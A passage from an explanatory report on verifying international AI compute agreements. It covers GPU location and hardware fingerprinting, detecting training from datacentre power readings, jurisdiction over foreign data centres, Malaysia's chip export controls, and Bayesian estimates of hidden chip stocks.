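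Their landmarks are about 850 RIPE Atlas anchors, computers with verified locations that constantly measure the delays between one another. Converting those delays to distances would be unreliable, because a round trip of about 20 milliseconds can correspond to anything from 250 to 1,100 km. GeoFINDR instead looks for landmarks whose delays resemble those of the rented machine:

1. It selects about 15 well-spread landmarks around the declared location and times a reply from each.
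2. It searches the anchors' records for other landmarks with similar delays to the same 15.
3. It estimates the machine's position as a weighted centre of the best matches.
4. It repeats the process from the new position until two successive estimates are within a set distance, usually 100 km.

Ider and Laurent tested GeoFINDR on a campus computer in Evry, 25 km south of Paris, which stood in for a cloud machine. They gave the program the true location and 23 false ones, from Amsterdam to Tokyo. With good settings, the mean error was 22.6 km, and tests took less than a minute on average. The reported average or median errors of earlier methods were roughly 90 to 170 km.

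The result is limited because it comes from one computer in an area full of landmarks. Always guessing "Paris" would have given an error of about 25 km. When Ider and Laurent removed the landmarks around Paris, only four of the 24 estimates were within 50 km of the computer. Even when they gave the program the true location, its estimate was 304 km away. Their rule treats a difference of more than 100 km as a sign of a lie, so it would have flagged an honest provider.

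Even without nearby landmarks, GeoFINDR could still expose a large lie about location, such as a provider claiming that a machine in France is in Japan. But Ider and Laurent have not tested it against fast private links, VPN tunnels or tampering. The provider also controls the server that runs the test and could forge the landmarks' replies, because ordinary pings are not signed. GeoFINDR is therefore better suited to catching careless or mistaken providers than to catching a state that has prepared for the test.

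### Recognising the hardware from inside a job

Alpay and Alpay try to identify the GPU as well as its location. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to read from different parts of the memory. The resulting map of delays depends on the chip's internal layout. The program needs no special privileges, serial number or manufacturer's key.

They tried this on five rented GPUs, and the maps clearly distinguished three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The V100's memory behaved as a single block. The H200's 132 processing units fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's half of the memory took 31 clock cycles longer. The B200, which joins two pieces of silicon, had two groups of 74 and a delay of 30 cycles. A provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would struggle to imitate the B200's pattern.

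The evidence on individual chips is weaker. The map of an RTX 5090 hardly changed during a six-hour test, and the program never confused that GPU with an RTX PRO 6000. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether the map can distinguish two chips of the same model, which a verifier would need to do to detect that 5,000 H100s had been swapped for another 5,000. Tee and Happel's fingerprint is more relevant to that problem because they tested it on GPUs of a single model.

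To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed signals from 169 RIPE Atlas devices to the machine that hosted the B200, as in a delay-based check. They discarded one physically impossible result. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. In a cruder test that timed signals to 30 landmarks, they could not tell Sofia from Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay argue that combining the two measurements defeats a relay, in which a machine at the declared place answers on behalf of a chip elsewhere. This seems too optimistic, because the network test times a reply from an open port on the host, while the memory test runs separately on the GPU. A cryptographic fingerprint of both results shows that nobody has altered the record since, but not that one machine produced both. A dishonest provider could answer the network test in Sofia and forward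 the memory test to a genuine B200 in another country.

### Why the server that answers may not have run the model

The same problem is worse for someone who uses a model through a website or an *API*, an interface that programs use to send requests. They cannot run GeoFINDR or a memory test on the provider's servers. The request usually goes first to a gateway, which checks the account and passes the request to a computer that runs the model. The user sees only the address of the gateway, which may be in Frankfurt while the chip is in Texas.

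Timing the whole answer does not help much in locating a model, because the model's computing time is long and irregular. If the time to produce the first word varies by 50 milliseconds, the distance over fibre is uncertain by 5,000 km.

Routing can also change from one minute to the next, so even a correct result is weak evidence of where requests will run the next day. An auditor with access to the provider's logs could get stronger evidence by sending a few hundred ordinary-looking requests at random times, then asking which server handled each one. It could compare the answers with the server's own job log and with the chip inventory at that site. The provider could still falsify all three records, but it would have to keep them consistent without knowing which requests came from the auditor.

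None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can copy the file and run it on their own hardware, often a single eight-chip server, so the developer receives no requests to refuse or log. A licence can forbid use in certain countries and give the developer grounds to sue a company that openly ignores it, but no technical check can confirm that every copy has stayed in the permitted zone. A verifier can at most monitor the chips that might run these models, and even a strict threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would miss such a server.

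### Telling training from serving

Even if Site 7 has the right chips and customers, someone could secretly train a model there at night. Suppose the invented party declares that the site only runs finished models (*inference*), and the operator falsifies its job logs to match.

Power use may reveal whether a data centre is training a model or running inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the power supply. The verifier would own the meter, so the check would not depend on the operator's records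 or on software in the chips.

The rhythm is not perfectly regular, since one slow or overheated GPU delays all the others. A test for a fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a *Viterbi tracker*, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

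score = (total contrast − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the ratio between the swing's strength at the chosen frequency and its strength at a typical frequency in the same frame. Each step of 0.0625 cycles per second between frames subtracts one point from the score. A drifting but persistent rhythm scores well, while random fluctuations do not, because following them requires too many steps. The program reports training if the score exceeds about 0.91, which happened for only 1 per cent of the simulated inference sites.

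The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancel out, and detection falls to 32 per cent. Taking only one reading a second has a similar effect. An ordinary half-hourly billing meter would be useless, as would the yearly energy reports the EU collects. But suitable meters are not unusual, and a site would need far fewer of them than it has chips.

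When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected 96 to 100 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. These figures all come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from published research on power grids but had to write their own model of inference, which they have not checked against measurements from a real site.

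They also simulated eight ways to hide a run, such as adding random pauses or mixing in other work. The tracker still detected every run when training made up only 20 per cent of the load, which at Site 7 would be about 5,000 chips. Only large, irregular changes in the amount of work per training step hid many runs. The best version hid 73 per cent of the five-minute windows without slowing the chips down. But it made the model learn less efficiently, so reaching the same result in a small experiment took 93 per cent more compute. With a full day of readings, the tracker detected 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run.

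An operator with twice the chips it needs might accept that overhead. The 93 per cent figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the overhead at full scale could be quite different. The operator could also install batteries that charge and discharge with each cycle, so that the meter records a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they suggest putting the meter between the batteries and the chips. Grid operators may want such batteries anyway, so their presence would not be evidence of cheating.

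The test does not cover training that lacks a shared rhythm. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses much of its compute to generate answers, so it might look more like inference. Honest operators can also produce a rhythm, for instance by processing large batches of documents. If a verifier restarted the day-long test every morning at all 20 sites, it would expect about seven false alarms a year from ordinary serving, and more if some sites ran batch work that resembled training.

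The verifier also cannot tell from the power reading who is training. After an alarm at Site 7, the verifier would need the allocation logs for those hours, the names of any customers using resellers, and an explanation from whichever customer had the most chips. If the logs showed only small inference jobs but the meter recorded a strong rhythm in power use all night, the operator would have to explain the difference.

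## Who has the legal power to look and to act

If the operator of Site 7 refused to explain its power readings, the verifier would need someone with the legal authority to insist. That authority consists of four separate powers:

- to demand a report, in which a company states facts about its chips, sites or customers
- to enter a site and count or test what is there, whether or not the operator agrees
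- to compel a company to hand over records it already holds, such as invoices and allocation logs
- to punish, for instance by fining a company, cutting off its supplies or prosecuting its managers

An authority often has only some of the powers to search, require reports and punish. IAEA inspectors can enter declared nuclear plants but cannot punish anyone. BIS can fine a company in Malaysia but cannot search its building without permission. Malaysia can search the building, but in November 2026 it had no rule requiring data centres to report how many GPUs they held. A company's existing records are usually better evidence than reports it writes for an authority, because it made the records for its own purposes before anyone asked.

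### Four grounds for claiming one building

*Jurisdiction* is a state's legal authority over people, places or conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains two principles on which states claim jurisdiction over data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A state may also claim jurisdiction over a data centre because the data of the state's residents is stored there. US export law relies on a fourth ground, the origin of the goods.

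Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre with Nvidia chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Its customers include a French hospital group and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Malaysia can claim jurisdiction because the building is on its territory. The United States can claim it on two grounds, the operator's nationality and the chips' origin. France can regulate the use of French patients' data, and China can give orders to the subsidiary's parent company. All four may regulate some of what happens in the building, and their rules may conflict.

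The claim based on origin is the most disputed. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community objected that goods have no nationality. Malaysia's trade ministry takes a similar position today. According to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, the ministry says Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account.

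International law gives states much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. In practice, this usually means the other state must consent. So of the four states, only Malaysia has the right to send officials into the Johor building without another state's consent.

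### A claim is not control

Richardson and colleagues make the same distinction for data centres. A government that claims jurisdiction may not be able to compel access to data, restrict the use of compute or enforce its rules. Whether it can depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

To estimate how far claims based on nationality might extend, they compiled a list of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, leaving out the United States. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment, which Richardson and colleagues use as a proxy for computing capacity. They combine this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States:

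0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

On this estimate, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about three quarters of the world's compute, through either territory or the operator's nationality. The figure is rough, partly because Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36 per cent of the investment. If US companies ran all of that, the total would be 93 per cent. Missing data on Chinese projects could mean the estimate is too high. The 54 per cent also comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that big cloud companies use, so it may not hold for all compute.

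Claims based on the chips' origin may reach even further, because every AI project with public information about its GPUs used American designs. That reach would shrink if other countries' chips became competitive, but the claim over American operators would remain. Richardson and colleagues expect, however, that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries, so the 76 per cent is better evidence of where it could start negotiating than of what it could inspect.

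A French case shows how legal claims based on a provider's nationality can affect its customers. At a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through the purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public institutions. Microsoft held the data in the European Union, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored.

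Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, stressed the limits of that law at another sworn hearing in May 2026. She said that US authorities need a judge's approval to obtain the content of customers' data, and must show probable cause that it contains evidence of a serious crime. She also said that Microsoft contests such requests and has never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, according to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Her statement doesn't contradict Carniaux's, since the law may still allow such a disclosure even if none has happened.

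A verifier would mostly want an operator's own allocation logs, rather than its customers' files. A state could probably use the same legal ground to make its companies hand over logs from sites abroad, without sending anyone there. But the CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations, so verifying a treaty would need separate legislation, and the host country might forbid the company to comply.

Companies can also weaken a claim by changing who runs a site. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, a French cloud that uses Microsoft's technology. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control. Google described a similar arrangement at S3NS, a cloud company that Thales controls, where Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. If such a company took over the Johor site, the United States would keep its claim through the chips' origin but lose its claim through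 the operator, even though no chip had moved. A declaration should therefore give each site's operator and the operator's parent company as well as the address.

### How far US export law reaches

US agencies summarise their position as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). If a distributor in Singapore sells a controlled chip to a Malaysian company, which sells it to a Chinese one, US rules apply to each sale, and each foreign seller can be liable. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for later sales unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the chips. If they see warning signs, they must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers.

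BIS's powers to obtain records depend on where the holder is. It can ask a person in the United States for records, issue a subpoena if the person refuses, and have the Commerce Department ask a court to enforce the subpoena. People abroad who must keep records under the export rules must also produce them on request, but BIS's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* mentions no subpoena or court order for them. If such a company in Johor refuses, it breaks US law and BIS may penalise it, but the penalty would not itself get BIS the records.

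BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies without another government's help, but collecting them is harder if the company has no assets or business within American reach. The Commerce Department can instead cut off a company's supplies, as it tried to do by blacklisting Megaspeed, but the company can keep running the chips it already has. Criminal cases depend more on other governments, because the Justice Department usually needs extradition to bring a defendant from abroad to court. Seven months after the Super Micro indictment, the manager from the company's Taiwan office had still not appeared in court.

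Entering a foreign data centre requires consent. BIS can obtain the operator's consent in advance by making inspections a condition of a licence, but the host government can still object. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. The policy gives companies a reason to press their governments to cooperate. However, an honest company can lose its suppliers because of its government's decision, and BIS still doesn't learn whether the chips are there.

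Following chips through several foreign owners is harder than checking one building, because BIS would need records from each company and might have to visit each one. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal cooperation agreements between governments. They suggest using document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

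### Malaysia's permits and missing records

Malaysia has more legal power over the chips on its territory than the United States does, but it has known much less about them. Since 14 July 2025, exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The law also requires at least 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that an item will be misused, even if it is not on the official list of strategic goods, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

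The permit rule has two weaknesses. It does not apply to imports, so it creates no list of the chips that enter Malaysia. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, it also relies on a "catch-all" power over goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear how a court would apply that power to servers on their way to a commercial AI company.

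In November 2026, Malaysian ministers gave differing accounts of what they could investigate. On 10 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because nobody had presented evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. Two days later, he said that if the company bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, he could not see what law would allow an investigation.

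His ministry sounded firmer on 13 November. It confirmed that Speedmatrix could import chips without a permit, but said it was working with customs to find out whether any had since left the country and whether this was legal. CNA reports that the ministry also denied ever having "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and said any visits by its officials to the data centres were part of regular monitoring. Megaspeed had cited the ministry's inspections to show that it had done nothing wrong, so the denial makes them much weaker evidence.

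The next day, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips through Malaysia since April 2025. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that the trade ministry was leading the inquiry, which also involved customs, the central bank and the tax authority. Saifuddin did not say whether police were investigating Speedmatrix or had found evidence of diversion.

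These statements are easier to reconcile if importing and re-exporting are treated separately. Speedmatrix broke no Malaysian permit rule by importing chips and using them in a data centre. Re-exporting them without a permit would be an offence, and existing law allowed the police to investigate it. Johari's remark therefore seems right about the conduct he described, but it was too broad as an account of what Malaysia could investigate.

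Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. If any of these chips left Malaysia before the permit rule began on 14 July 2025, investigators might have to rely on other offences, such as false customs declarations.

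Johari said on 18 November that he had not seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips. Investigators would look for shipping manifests and customs declarations (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). A deputy minister confirmed the next day that local authorities would conduct their own review under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Manifests can expose a legitimate exporter that forgot its permit, but a smuggler is unlikely to have filed an accurate manifest. A search for GPUs might miss the shipment of supposed "storage chassis" that reached Shanghai from Malaysia in May 2025.

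### What the disclosure law would and would not collect

On 12 November, Johari announced the government's longer-term answer, a law that would require data-centre operators to disclose their locations, their power consumption, the number of GPUs they import, and the identities of operators and *hyperscale* customers (the largest cloud companies). The government plans to monitor sites throughout their working lives, not only when it approves them. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.

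Johari did not say whether the law would require reporting of GPU models and serial numbers or provide for inspections. Without serial numbers or inspections, officials would have only import totals and power readings, which could not show whether the original chips were still there.

The duty would also cover only GPUs under US export controls, as Johari said in a written reply quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. That would suit a government trying to help enforce American rules, but a treaty inspector would also need to know about Chinese chips and any others outside those controls, because they belong in the expected total.

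Johari's ministry also did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the same article, points out that operators had not previously had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. A disclosure law can override those agreements, but operators can still report only what they know.

The ministry responsible for the data-centre bill expects to present it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves. In the meantime, Malaysia has to enforce its permit rule with existing records. On 1 December 2026, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers so that officials could record them and monitor whether equipment later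 left the country.

Each government therefore has something the other needs:

| Power | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a report | Planned, with a bill expected in 2027 | From exporters, and from buyers as a licence condition |
| Enter a site in Malaysia | Through its own officials, who already make monitoring visits | Only with consent |
| Compel records | From companies in Malaysia, during an investigation | By subpoena at home, but not by any stated court procedure abroad |
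| Punish | Re-exports without a permit and false customs statements | Fines and loss of supplies from a distance; prison only after an arrest |

US officials can get sales records from Nvidia and other American sellers, and the November rule on remote access will give them more names. If they shared these records and names with Malaysia, customs officers could compare deliveries with what was in the buildings. Johari has offered to tell US officials, on request, about sites with particular GPUs. But this cooperation has limits. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that, on the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

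### Non-parties, military sites and foreign owners

A treaty could replace some of these requests with a right of access, but only among the states that joined. Under international law, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they never accepted the inspections it requires of states without nuclear weapons.

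An AI treaty would have the same problem if a company moved its servers to a country outside the treaty. Under the nationality principle, the company's home state could still order it to report those servers, but inspectors would need the host country's permission to see them. Parties could agree to sell chips only to countries that admit inspectors. That would be a strong incentive while so few firms make advanced chips, but it would not affect chips the country already had.

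Military sites are hard to inspect even under a treaty. Standard nuclear safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a party can request a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another party's territory, including a military base, where managed access protects the host's secrets. No party is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. The right may still deter some cheating, but there are no known inspections from which to judge how well it works.

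A blanket military exemption for AI chips would be a serious weakness, because the same H100 can work at a university or an army base. Limiting the number of exempt chips would be safer, though even a low limit could leave many hidden. If a treaty exempted 5 per cent of the invented party's expected 560,000 chips, 28,000 could be at closed military sites, which is more than the party has at any declared site.

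Nuclear safeguards agreements cover material on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. If an AI treaty used similar wording, the host state and the operator's home state might both have to declare a foreign-owned data centre. If both declarations listed serial numbers, inspectors could compare them and ask about any differences. Without serial numbers, inspectors might count the same 25,000 chips twice and wrongly conclude that a party had declared everything.

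Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. The agency later began considering a much wider range of information about each state. A 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, also gave inspectors access to more places, but only in states that chose to accept it.

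### Four closed sites

The invented party has 15 sites on its own territory and five in a country whose law gives nobody the power to demand entry. Suppose that the operator of one foreign site lets the inspectors in voluntarily, while the other four refuse. Inspectors can then reach 16 sites with 25,000 chips each:

accessible share = 400,000 ÷ 560,000 = 71%

Because the expected stock is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from about 66 to 78 per cent. The inspectors cannot reach the other 160,000 chips. Of these, 100,000 are supposedly at the four closed sites and 60,000 are missing from the declaration.

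Enforceable coverage is 375,000 ÷ 560,000, or 67 per cent, slightly lower than the accessible share. It excludes the foreign site that admits inspectors by choice, because its operator could change its mind before the next visit. A refusal by the other four doesn't show that chips are missing there. The operators may be protecting trade secrets, or their host may object to foreign inspectors.

If the operators are the party's own companies, the party could still order them to produce records or bring the chips home. If all 100,000 chips returned to sites where inspectors had a right of entry, the accessible share would rise to 89 per cent, the same as declared coverage. It could not rise further until someone found the 60,000 missing chips, which may or may not be within reach of the party's law. The table treats chips as visible if an outsider can locate them or at least the building that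 supposedly holds them.

| Case | The invented party's chips | Comparable real case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and enforceable | 375,000 at the 15 sites at home | A known data centre in the United States with an American operator | Nothing in law, though someone still has to inspect |
| Visible only | 25,000 at the foreign site that admits inspectors, and 100,000 at four closed sites whose buildings satellites can see | The Nvidia rack that reporters traced to Shanghai, which US officials cannot enter a building to seize | A right of entry, or the host's consent |
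| Enforceable only | Any of the 60,000 missing chips that are on the party's own territory | Chips in Malaysia whose importers the government cannot name | Records that lead to an address |
| Neither | Any of the 60,000 that are in a country outside the treaty | Smuggled chips at unknown sites in China, from the US point of view | Both an address and a right of entry |

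## Judging compliance from incomplete evidence

In the invented example, the verifier has now found a gap of 60,000 chips in the accounts, carried out several searches that found nothing, and been refused entry to four sites. This evidence doesn't settle whether the party is hiding chips, but the verifier can still estimate how likely that is, see which assumptions the estimate depends on, and decide what to ask for next.

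### Combining several searches

Suppose the verifier looks for the missing chips in satellite images, in electricity records and by interviewing suppliers. If a hidden stock of 60,000 chips exists, these searches would find it with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. All three figures are invented. If the searches are independent, the probability that all of them miss the stock is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

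Together they have a 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 chance of finding it, although the best of them alone has only a 0.5 chance.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, do the same calculation for two mechanisms that a cheat could evade with probabilities of 20 and 5 per cent. Thechance of evading both is only 1 per cent, but this assumes that the mechanisms are independent, meaning that a cheat who evades one is no more likely to evade the other. Satellite images and electricity records are probably not independent, because spreading chips among small buildings hides them from both.

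Suppose the party is equally likely to have put all the chips in one large building or to have scattered them:

| Search | Chance of success, one large building | Chance of success, scattered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Electricity records | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Interviews | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| At least one of the three | 0.985 | 0.271 | 0.63 |

Each search has the same average chance of success as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds has fallen from 0.79 to 0.63. It would fall to 0.5 if the weaker searches could find only stocks that the satellites would also find. It cannot go lower, because the satellite search has a 0.5 chance by itself.

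Evading one search can also make another more likely to succeed. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. The state may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's staff might talk. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore prefer a method that fails for different reasons over a slightly better version of one it already has.

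### From a gap to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hidden stock exists than if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier initially estimates a 10 per cent chance that the party has a hidden stock of 60,000 chips, or odds of 1 to 9. This starting figure, the *prior*, is also invented. A real verifier might base it on the party's past conduct and how much it would gain by cheating.

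If the stock exists, a gap of 60,000 is just what the accounts should show on average. If it doesn't, the gap is 2.4 standard errors away from the expected value of zero. For errors that follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is:

e^(2.4² ÷ 2) ≈ 17.8

The odds become 1/9 × 17.8 ≈ 1.98, which is a probability of 1.98 ÷ 2.98, or 66 per cent.

The three searches then find nothing. Assuming no false positives, that would happen 21 per cent of the time if the stock existed and always if it didn't. The odds that the stock exists fall to 1.98 × 0.21 ≈ 0.42, a probability of 29 per cent. If shared weaknesses reduce the chance that at least one search would find the stock to 0.5, the odds fall only to 0.99, a probability of about 50 per cent.

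| Chance at the start | After the gap | After failed searches with a joint chance of 0.79 | After failed searches with a joint chance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 48% | 16% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% | 29% | 50% |
| 25% | 86% | 55% | 75% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% | 90% |

A friendly government that puts the probability of non-compliance at 1 per cent and a hostile one that puts it at 50 per cent could accept the same evidence and end up at 4 and 79 per cent. The verifier could report the combined likelihood ratio, 17.8 × 0.21 ≈ 3.7, and let each government apply it to its own starting odds.

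The ratio of 17.8 overstates the case for a hidden stock, because it compares an honest party with one whose hidden stock exactly matches the gap. If every size of hidden stock up to 120,000 chips is equally likely, the ratio drops to about 9, and the gap raises the chance that the party is hiding chips from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, rather than to 66 per cent.

Innocent explanations matter more. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a misunderstanding about dates has added 60,000 chips to the gap, whether or not the party is hiding any. The likelihood ratio then falls to 3.3, and the gap raises the chance of a hidden stock to only 27 per cent. Dated delivery records would bring that figure back up to 66 per cent if they ruled the misunderstanding out, or down to below 1 per cent if they confirmed it. The verifier could therefore learn more by requesting those records than by running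 a satellite search that has only an even chance of success.

The same method applies to the four sites where operators refused entry. If operators with something to hide refuse 90 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent, one refusal multiplies the odds of concealment by 1.5, which would raise its probability from 29 per cent to 38. The other three refusals may add little, since all four operators could be following the same advice from their host government.

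### What nuclear inspectors are willing to conclude

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state in standard wording, not as a probability, and the wording depends on what its inspectors were able to check. For a state with an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For some states that also have an Additional Protocol in force, it draws the *broader conclusion* that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. This evaluation can take years, and the state receives the narrower wording until it is complete. The agency has recently drawn the broader conclusion for roughly 70 states a year, and it must reconsider each one annually.

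The narrower conclusion is not an accusation, and Iraq's case shows why the agency separates it from the broader one. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the routine inspections. The earlier findings about declared material had been largely accurate, but they provided almost no evidence about undeclared activities.

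A clean visit to a declared building is about equally likely whether or not undeclared ones exist, so even a hundred such visits barely change the odds that they do. After Iraq, the agency's governing board reaffirmed its right to request special inspections at undeclared places. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which can reveal work that a state has not declared.

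For AI compute, the narrower conclusion would be that declared chips remained at their declared sites and in permitted use. The verifier cannot yet conclude even that about the invented party, because inspectors can reach only 16 of the 20 sites and counting chips does not show how they are being used. A broader conclusion would also require an explanation for the gap, a right to visit undeclared buildings, and searches with a good chance of finding a hidden site. Chips may be harder to verify than uranium in one respect, because a server leaves no telltale particles behind when it is removed from a building.

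Harack and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an unequal burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove that it lacks one. They point out that a finite supply of compute helps, because every chip that inspectors account for reduces what a party could be hiding. Worldwide, though, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing of owners, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

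Deciding how much certainty is enough is a political judgement. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a state's hardware and ask how worrying the other 20 per cent would be, but they find no general answer. For the invented party, 20 per cent of the expected stock would be 112,000 chips. That might be tolerable under an agreement to share safety tests but unacceptable under one to halt frontier training.

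### Resolving a discrepancy

An agreement should set out what happens after a discrepancy before anyone has found one, since a party under suspicion will dispute every step that the text leaves open. A procedure for the 60,000-chip gap might have five steps, with a timetable that is only illustrative:

1. **Query, on day 1.** The verifier sends the party its calculation and asks about dates, definitions and chips in transit. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that favours a standing commission of experts from both sides, where such questions are routine and don't amount to an accusation.
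2. **Records, by day 14.** The party supplies documents with serial numbers. If these reduce the gap to 40,000, the likelihood ratio for a hidden stock of that size is only 3.6, so a 10 per cent prior rises to 29 per cent instead of 66.
3. **Visit, by day 30.** Inspectors concentrate on the places and people that the records leave in doubt, with larger samples and more interviews. The IAEA sometimes takes a plant's whole inventory again, which is slow and costly, so an operator has good reason to keep its books in order.
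4. **Deadline, on day 60.** Any question still unanswered becomes a breach in its own right. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could either treat a refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation or define it as a procedural violation. A procedural violation is easier to establish, because nobody has to prove that the hidden chips exist.
5. **Referral.** The verifier reports to the member governments what it checked, what remains unexplained and which innocent explanations it has ruled out. The governments then choose a response, such as sanctions or tighter export controls.

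The referral should also address who is responsible, since a company that hid chips may have deceived its own government as well. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations as a partial test of whether the government was complicit. A host government should normally notice violations on its territory before an international inspector does, so one that reports them is less likely to be complicit than one that stays silent.

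In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, pausing 500,000 chips for 30 days would cost $720 million. The pause would not stop the 60,000 chips under suspicion, which are missing from the declaration. A pause makes more sense when inspectors suspect secret training at a declared site. If they suspect a hidden stock, it would mainly pressure the party to answer.

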